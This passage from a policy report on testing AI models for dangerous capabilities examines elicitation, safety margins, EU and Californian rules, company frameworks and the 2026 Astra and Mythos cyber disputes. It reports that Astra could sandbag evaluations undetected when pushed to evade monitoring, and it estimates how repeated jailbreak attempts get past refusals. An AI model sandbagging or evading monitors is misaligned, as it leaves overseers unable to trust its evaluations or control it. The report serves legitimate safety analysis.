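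The main question here is often what the model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. The episode shows that internal use can be reversible, but only if the failures are small enough to recover from. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a sufficiently powerful model could do irreversible harm during training or internal use, before the tests planned for its release.

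Outsiders are badly placed to measure any of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have to a company's systems, staff and documents. It recommends starting with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models behave as intended. For internal use, the permissions may matter as much as any score, because an agent can't misuse training runs if it has no way to start them.

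### How much safety margin to leave

A decision based on a test result has to remain sound after the test, until someone can change it. A safety margin is the distance between the measured result and the level the developer considers unacceptable. It has to cover at least chance variation in the test, the possibility that attackers are better than the red team, and improvements in methods before the next test.

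This invented example uses an older, weaker model than the one in the table. The developer doesn't want the four criminals to succeed more than 20% of the time, even if they have the weights. The red team, playing the criminals, succeeds 8% of the time. The developer allows 3 percentage points for chance and 4 for a weak red team, and expects better methods to add 1 point a month.

- If it repeats the test every six months, the highest rate it should expect is 8 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 21%, which is too high.
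- If it repeats the test every three months, the figure is 8 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 18%, which leaves a little time to respond.
- If it publishes the weights and wants the decision to hold for three years, the figure is 8 + 3 + 4 + 36 = 51%.

The measured capability is the same in each case, but a result that is good enough for a service tested every three months can be far from good enough for an open-weight release, where the safety margin has to cover years of future improvements. Those improvements won't follow a straight line, and Eli and Joel tried to forecast them but failed for lack of data. This uncertainty justifies a larger margin where mistakes are permanent, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be.

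Companies also need to explain how they set the allowance for stronger attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 75% for explaining why its elicitation would match that of likely attackers. The company's policy listed fine-tuning, groups of cooperating agents and better prompts, and promised to take the attackers' resources into account. The reviewers wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much computing it used for fine-tuning. Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the allowance in the example should be 4 points or 40.

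Another kind of margin applies to models that don't exist yet. Developers may look for an early warning, such as a less dangerous ability that they expect to appear first, and prepare stronger safeguards when they find it. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability may appear before the next test, or at the same time as the warning sign. Testing more often helps if the warning sign appears shortly before the dangerous ability, but not if they appear together.

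### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists. A model capable of serious harm may add little risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. In the table, the criminals succeed 40% of the time with the weights and 5% without the model, so the weights add 35 percentage points. If another open-weight model had already raised their success rate to 30%, publishing this one would add only 10 percentage points.

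Both figures are correct, but the 35 points measure how much this model adds to a world without comparable AI, while the 10 points measure how much one more release adds now. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI from historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice, then estimates how much language models change it. A company deciding whether to release a model usually cares more about what it adds to the alternatives that exist today.

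Comparing each release only with today's alternatives can hide the build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn about. If seven releases each add 5 percentage points, the criminals' success rate rises from 5% to 40%, though no single release looks important. A company can guard against this by reporting both the total and the increase from each release, and by setting a limit on each.

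Attackers must also be able to rely on the alternative. A closed model with the same ability isn't equivalent to open weights, since its developer can monitor users and withdraw access. Other open-weight models are therefore a better comparison for gpt-oss than o3 is. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what attackers might get by tricking the public product. That gives a generous estimate of what someone could get temporarily.

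Even a good comparison of success rates isn't yet an estimate of harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that capability results have to be turned into risk assessments before they can guide important decisions. In the simplest version, the expected number of additional successful attacks is

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀,

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each succeeds, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the model. If 50 groups like the one in the table would each try once either way, publishing the weights leads to 50 × 0.40 − 50 × 0.05 = 17.5 more successful attacks. If an easier attack also attracts another 50 groups, the figure rises to 100 × 0.40 − 50 × 0.05 = 37.5. The number of attempts can therefore matter as much as the success rate, and no test of the model will reveal it.

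### A form for the claim

A useful claim about dangerous capability fills in seven blanks: these weights, this actor, these methods, this budget, this task and this reliability, compared with this alternative. For the model in the table, it might read:

*With the published weights, four people with ordinary programming skills, using public scaffolds and fine-tuning on at most 1,000 examples, with $20,000 and one month, would break into a network like the one tested in about 40% of attempts, compared with 5% using the tools they could otherwise get.*

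To claim that the model is not dangerous in this way, a developer would replace "about 40%" with "less than" some figure. It would also have to date the claim, since methods improve, and give evidence that its red team was at least as good as the people it stood in for.

A claim of dangerous capability doesn't establish what level of success is unacceptable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference, distinguishes the descriptive claim that a model reaches a certain score from the normative claim that it is safe enough. People can agree on every detail of the descriptive claim and still disagree about whether a 10-point increase is acceptable, because they differ on how bad the harm would be or how much the model's benefits are worth.

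The form also shows what is missing from existing evidence. Here it is for the two studies from the start of this section.

| Blank | OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss | Active Site's main result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A near-final version of gpt-oss-120b | Leading models from three companies, mid-2025 |
| Actor | A skilled team that couldn't build such a model | People with little or no laboratory experience |
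| Methods | Further training and web browsing | Ordinary chat, with no safety classifiers |
| Budget | Computing worth millions of dollars | Up to 39 four-hour sessions |
| Task | Written questions about biology | Three laboratory tasks with harmless materials |
| Reliability | A score on each test | 5.2% completed all three |
| Alternative | Other open-weight models and o3 | The internet without AI, at 6.6% |

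OpenAI's tests combine a strong actor with a task far from the real work, while Active Site's trial combines a weaker actor with a task closer to it. We can't estimate from either study how often a skilled team with fine-tuned weights would succeed in a laboratory.

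## Which capability laws and company frameworks test for

Laws and company policies rarely specify all seven parts of a claim about dangerous capability. Most name a level of ability or a kind of harm and leave the developer to decide which user, methods and budget to assume. Some also refer to different quantities in different clauses.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread through products that other companies build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the definition compares models with each other, a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear, even if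 its weights haven't changed. The definition doesn't specify the prompts, tools or budget for the comparison.

To make the category easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can calculate training compute before anyone has tested the model, but it is a stand-in for capability, whether latent, measured or effective.

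The stand-in misses whatever people add after training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, then adds methods with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, meaning that they help as much as five times the training compute would. The model now performs like an unenhanced one that took

4 × 10^24 × 5 = 2 × 10^25 operations,

which is twice the threshold, but its own training compute is still 60% below it. In general, with a gain of g, a model needs only 10^25/g operations to reach the performance that the threshold represents. For gains of 5 to 20, the main range that Davidson and colleagues found, that is between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^23.

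The threshold can still work for methods that help all models equally, if developers also add them to larger models. If every model gains fivefold, the ranking stays the same, and the Act's definition depends on the ranking. But many methods don't help all models equally. A ranking also doesn't measure absolute danger, and a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if larger models do it better.

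The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to the category, using criteria in the Act that include benchmark results and the tools the model has access to. The duties may therefore still apply to the model in the example, even though the automatic presumption does not.

The threshold can also cover too many models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice for complying with the Act. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the final text in 2025, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold and explore others based on capability.

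### The EU Code of Practice

The voluntary Code's safety chapter comes much closer than the Act to specifying a test. It applies to providers of models, not systems, but states that their assessments should cover, as far as they can foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when people use it.

For risk assessment, the chapter generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A provider therefore can't test only the safeguarded version in its chatbot. When the chapter compares models with each other, however, "model" means a single version.

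The chapter's glossary defines elicitation as technical work that allows accurate measurement of the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This makes the target a latent capability, but "likely" limits the methods E to those that someone can be expected to use successfully, which excludes a scaffold that nobody is likely to build.

Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum requirements. Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the misuse actors in the provider's risk scenarios, and their elicitation must at least match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools. Expected use includes products the provider is planning or considering, as well as known uses of similar models. The first requirement concerns the capability a reference actor could reach, while the second is closer to effective capability.

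Either requirement can be the harder one to meet. A company that sells a coding agent may have a better scaffold than any criminal, so testing with a criminal's tools would understate what its own product can do. For a chatbot company, testing only the product could understate what an attacker can do, because the attacker can connect the model to hacking tools that the chatbot lacks.

The European Commission's text is less definite about how much effort evaluations require. Evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The text describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but sets no minimum number of tokens. It also requires a safety margin without specifying its size. The margin only has to account for factors such as under-elicitation, improvements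 after the test and safeguard failures.

For outsiders who might steal a model, the chapter tells providers to consider attackers comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has no equivalent description of the people who might misuse a model, so each provider writes its own. A provider that assumes these people have few skills and resources can therefore satisfy the first requirement with weak elicitation, unless the regulator challenges the scenario.

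One exemption relies partly on measured capability. A provider can skip outside evaluation of a new model if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The exemption avoids repeated work on minor updates. But models that score the same in a simple setup can differ a lot in a strong one, as the scaffold comparisons earlier in this report showed.

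### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a technology news site, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but adding a new scaffold does not increase it.

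These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The law defines that risk by the harm: a model materially contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

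- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

The first item covers what the model gives a person, and the other two cover what it does itself. The phrase "could pose" suggests latent capability, but the law doesn't prescribe elicitation methods, a budget or a reference actor. A developer could comply with a weak test if it described the test honestly and did what it promised in its framework. The law relies on publication to expose weak testing, which works only if the published framework is detailed enough for outsiders to judge the tests.

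SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as an alternative source, but not a competitor's open-weight model.

OpenAI (2026) responds to the Californian law and the EU Code in a separate compliance document, and describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the compliance document's definition of systemic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework covers much larger harms: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model could therefore pose a risk that is large enough for the compliance document but too small for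 the Preparedness Framework.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 companies have since adopted similar ones, which then served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. Models at "High" capability significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and need safeguards before release. Models at "Critical" capability create a new kind of threat and need safeguards even during development. OpenAI was still using this April 2025 version when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists "capability or usage" thresholds instead. The table paraphrases some thresholds from both policies and gives the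 quantity each refers to.

| Threshold | What has to be true | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | The model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Uplift for a reference actor |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | With tools, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Latent capability |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong engineer as an assistant | Effective capability inside the company |
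| Anthropic, new biological or chemical weapons | A well-funded team could do without one of a few world-leading specialists | What a reference actor could reach |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | People rely heavily on a fairly capable model with wide access to sensitive assets | Use and capability together |
| Anthropic, automated research | The model could replace the research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Latent capability or an observed effect |

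A single score can't show whether all of these thresholds have been crossed. Anthropic could cross its threshold for misaligned AI by giving an existing model more access, without changing its weights. For automated research, it can look at the pace of AI progress as well as at tests, but an actual doubling of that pace would be a late warning.

Both companies also measure some of their thresholds against a fixed past date. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's example of a baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline avoids the problem described in the last section, where gradual build-up is missed because each release looks harmless next to the one before. But it doesn't measure what one more release adds today. Both policies therefore allow the company to consider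 competitors' models separately when it decides what to do, if it meets conditions that include acknowledging this publicly.

#### Required elicitation

OpenAI sets out the more specific method. Its tests should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". This means testing with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testing should include fine-tuning. The tests should therefore measure latent capability with E limited to a particular attacker's methods, though the framework's descriptions of attackers omit their money and time.

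The main text of Anthropic's policy prescribes no elicitation method. The company says AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It promises instead to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to publish its evidence and reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. This avoids tying the company to outdated tests, but makes it harder for outsiders to show that a particular test fell short of the policy.

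Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes steps to reduce it. Evaluators try to add suitable scaffolds so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. This is close to the EU Code's "can likely be attained" standard.

#### Margins

Under Anthropic's early policy, tests were supposed to give warning while a model's effective training compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) was still a factor of six below a dangerous level. A post-training method that improved a model as much as a sixfold or greater increase in effective training compute could use up that safety margin without any further training.

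In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin, because it couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques. Some of its other tests left out basic methods such as best-of-n and chain-of-thought prompting. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, according to the policy's history on its website (Anthropic 2026). The current policy's main text has no numerical margin.

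OpenAI has none either. It treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, says it takes this uncertainty into account, and reassesses as methods improve. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. A score above a preset "indicative threshold" informs that recommendation but doesn't determine it.

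### What system cards disclose

The 2025 review of company frameworks discussed in the last section looked for details of the resources companies assumed attackers would have and how much computing the companies spent on fine-tuning. OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a brief general statement on elicitation. OpenAI reports there that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including scaffolding and prompting where relevant, and that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more capability. The statement doesn't include how much effort OpenAI put into elicitation.

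The card gives more detail about individual tests. For one hacking test, it lists the files and tools the agent received and states that a task earned full credit if any of five attempts completely succeeded. The score therefore measures a form of coverage (whether at least one attempt succeeds) rather than the success rate of a single attempt.

The card is most informative about refusals. For four biology tests related to the High threshold, OpenAI reports both an ordinary score and an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

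| Test | Ordinary score | Refusals counted as right | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the adjustment moves the score from below the threshold to above it. The test has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. Counting those 16 as right gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

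The adjusted score is an upper bound on what the model could have scored without refusals in that particular setup, but a better scaffold could still raise it. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies might eventually change this.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra, with refusals removed. No score reached the indicative threshold on any of the four current tests. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 on one protein test and the ordinary version scored 0.40, so removing refusals doesn't always give the highest score. OpenAI reported the better result. It acknowledged that the thresholds for three of these tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

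The card also reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. This is a reason for caution about low scores, because it makes monitoring less reliable evidence that a model was trying. It doesn't show that Astra underperformed in this way in the biology tests, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.

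### "Cannot rule out"

Developers increasingly act before they have shown that a model is dangerous. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, December 2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in hacking. Scores on one set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but found it increasingly hard to be confident about this, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

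When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has an ability, it means that it doesn't have enough evidence to show that the model lacks the ability, and it may not have enough to show that the model has it either.

Suppose, using invented cutoffs, that a developer considers an ability ruled out when its probability is below 5% and established when it is above 95%. In the last section's example, the chance that the model had the ability was 29% after it failed the weaker test and just under 5% after it failed the stronger one. The developer could therefore rule out the ability only if the model failed the stronger test.

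If a policy requires safeguards only after a model has demonstrated an ability, a company can avoid them by testing badly. Requiring safeguards until the company has ruled the ability out gives it a reason to elicit well, because bad testing leaves the safeguards in place. This standard will sometimes require unnecessary safeguards for harmless models, and a company can weaken it by accepting poor evidence that the ability is absent.

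#### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It based this on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. To be Critical, a model must be able to do at least one of two things without detailed human guidance:

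- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a high-level goal.

OpenAI hadn't yet found that Astra met either condition, but it tightened security immediately. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until suitable safeguards were in place.

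Separately, agents running an OpenAI hacking test had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments as reasons for stricter controls, and describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay came from the uncertainty about Astra alone. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI also decided to revise its Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as the company's main security document.

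On 1 September OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Memorization may explain part of that score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

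These successes are much stronger evidence than the uncertainty in August, because each one shows that some setup works. But they don't establish that the threshold was met exactly as worded, because it refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert assessments that OpenAI describes involved a browser and an operating system. Generalizing from those examples to "many" took judgement, which OpenAI's framework allows.

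Irregular also tested the model and reported a more limited result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved every challenge in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about half of those on evading detection. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't refute OpenAI's finding, since a model can fail in one setup and succeed in another. The two companies may also have used different targets, tools and definitions of "hardened". Irregular's result does suggest that the ability is harder to bring out than the word "Critical" might imply.

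OpenAI released Astra two days after making the finding. The release was consistent with the finding because the threshold refers to latent capability, while the release decision concerned effective capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", but the decision to release it depended on whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

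The effective capability of OpenAI's model differs between customers. OpenAI initially reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. It obtained its published results on the recent flaws with Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

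Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would get past Astra's own refusals at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and Astra's separate filters and account monitoring should stop some of the attempts that get past its refusals. But a single refusal rate, like a single capability score, can make a system look safer than it is against someone who keeps trying.

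## The 2026 disputes over Claude Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic's strongest models were the subject of two public disputes in 2026. In April, security companies disagreed about how much better Claude Mythos Preview was than cheaper models at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, the US government restricted two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Specifying which weights, setup, budget and task each party was talking about resolves part of each dispute, but not all of it.

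### Anthropic's claim in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't release it to the public. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing flaws in important software before attackers could find them. An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of it. Anthropic claimed a large advance in both finding flaws and writing exploits.

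In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated system, ran Mythos Preview there in Claude Code, and asked it in a short prompt to find a security flaw. Each run focused on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Nobody told the model where the flaws were, but the scaffold gave it tools, divided up the work and checked the results.

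About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so $20,000 is the better estimate of the search's cost.

Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. In another test, each model ran once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of result, full control over what a program does next, on ten targets, while Opus 4.6 did not achieve it on any.

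### AISLE's reply

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tested whether cheaper models could analyse the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that each model received only the function (a short block of code) that contained the flaw, some background and sometimes a hint about what to consider. The model had no tools and gave a single reply.

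All eight models found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully and another explained most of it.

Fort, who founded AISLE, concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in the system and not the model. The test supports a narrower claim, that a cheap model can often explain a flaw once a person or a tool has picked out the code that contains it. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. The models also only discussed how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and didn't build or run an exploit.

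A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after FreeBSD's developers had repaired it. Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and they wrongly flagged it in 12 of 18 runs. If a model flagged sound functions at that rate and caught every real flaw, then in a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, it would report 6,670 functions, and 6,660 of those reports would be false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function closely resembles the flawed one, but even a much lower rate could overwhelm the people checking the reports.

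### How much the models were told

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same two flaws but gave them less help. It ran each model eight times, providing either the whole file or just the relevant function, along with a general request to find the vulnerability.

When given the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 never made the flawed function its main finding, and GPT-5.4 did so twice. Both models identified the flaw in all eight runs when given only the function. No model gave a complete answer on the OpenBSD flaw from the whole file. When given only the function, Opus 4.6 gave one complete answer and seven partial ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw every time.

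Semgrep concludes that none of the models finds either flaw without "extremely revealing hints". Its results support this only if the location of the function counts as such a hint. Eight runs are also few compared with Anthropic's thousand, so they could miss an ability that shows up only occasionally.

In *System Over Model*, Fort then tested cheap models without hand-picking the code they saw. He built a simple program that has a model describe each file, search it using prompts tuned to common kinds of flaw, and review every finding several times. Given the whole file, the program found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs, three with each of six models, and flagged the repaired version only once. One small open model had wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three of its earlier runs, but did not do so in three runs inside the program.

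GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs of Fort's program, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. The samples are small and the scoring rules differed, but the results suggest that the same model did much better with an improved scaffold. But Fort's team already knew about the flaw when it built the program, so the result is weaker evidence than the discovery of a new flaw would be.

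The program found new bugs when Fort ran it on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. It flagged hundreds of possible bugs. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that looked most promising, with help from AI coding assistants, and FreeBSD's developers have confirmed some as real. Using the models cost under $100 for all the experiments, not counting the reviewers' time. Fort expects this simple approach to miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system has found, and he doesn't report finding the harder OpenBSD flaw with it.

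| Test | Weights | What the model received | Runs | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Mythos Preview | A whole program, with tools and a file to focus on | About 1,000 on OpenBSD | Find unknown flaws |
| Fort, original test | Eight small or cheap models | One function, background and some hints | One, with some later repeats | Explain a known flaw |
| Semgrep | Five models, none of them Mythos | One file or function | Eight per model | Find a known flaw |
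| Fort, file test | Six cheaper models | One file, in a purpose-built scaffold | Three per model | Find a known flaw |
| Fort, FreeBSD scan | GPT-5.4-nano | About 35,000 files, in the same scaffold | One pass | Find unknown flaws |

### What remains of the April dispute

The claim that Mythos can find and exploit serious flaws is compatible with the claim that small models can recover much of the analysis, because the two describe different tasks. AISLE's results also don't contradict Anthropic's claim about exploits, because Fort didn't test it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

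Independent evidence supports that part of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three.

Some earlier comparisons had put the two models level. According to Epoch AI, one reason was that testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the weights saved before the one that Glasswing's members received. The name "Mythos Preview" therefore covers more than one set of weights, and AISI's results also differed between checkpoints. The checkpoint in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and never completed Cooling Tower. A newer checkpoint completed them in six and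 three of ten attempts, the figures given earlier.

It is still unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding flaws for the same money. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and more searching would turn up more flaws even with an older model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

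A fair test would run Mythos Preview and a cheaper model in both Anthropic's scaffold and AISLE's, on code with no published flaws, and spend $20,000 on each of the four combinations. The testers would count the confirmed flaws and the hours of human checking. None of the tests above does this. Anthropic's comparison over 7,000 starting points comes closest, but it fixed the number of runs rather than the cost. By Fort's estimate, Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so equal spending would allow many more runs of the older model.

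Later work has strengthened the case that the scaffold matters. APNIC Blog's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow in which one agent keeps a record of the investigation and decides which specialised agent to use next. Its designer reproduced some of the frontier findings and found new flaws with older Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. This shows that Mythos isn't necessary for finding serious flaws, but it doesn't show that the cheaper models find them as often as Mythos does.

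The parties also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Anthropic withheld the model on evidence that outsiders mostly couldn't check, because over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that people could later confirm it had them at the time. Fort worries that treating the ability as exclusive will discourage defenders from using tools they already have and give one supplier control of an important kind of defence. Carlini and colleagues worry that a careless release could favour attackers in the short term. Better measurements would help, but someone would still have to decide which of these risks is worse while the evidence is incomplete.

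All three companies had commercial reasons to prefer their own conclusions. Anthropic benefits if customers believe its model is uniquely capable. AISLE's system works with models from many developers, so AISLE benefits if the value lies in the system. It has since announced that it is joining the AI company Cohere. Semgrep sells code-scanning software and reported that filtering code before a model reads it works better than giving it whole files, a result it called "not unwelcome". Fort has pointed out that AISLE leads Anthropic in four of eight categories on a University of California, Berkeley tracker, including the total number of flaws found. Such totals depend on how long and how widely each company has searched, so they don't show which model is better.

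### How far open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later compared open and closed models on the same hacking tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a much longer task, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

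Each model had five attempts at each short task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and up to 100 million tokens for each run of The Last Ones. The ranking of comparable models didn't change when AISI raised the limit on short tasks to 50 million tokens. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It also considers the result on long attacks weaker evidence because it has few simulations of them.

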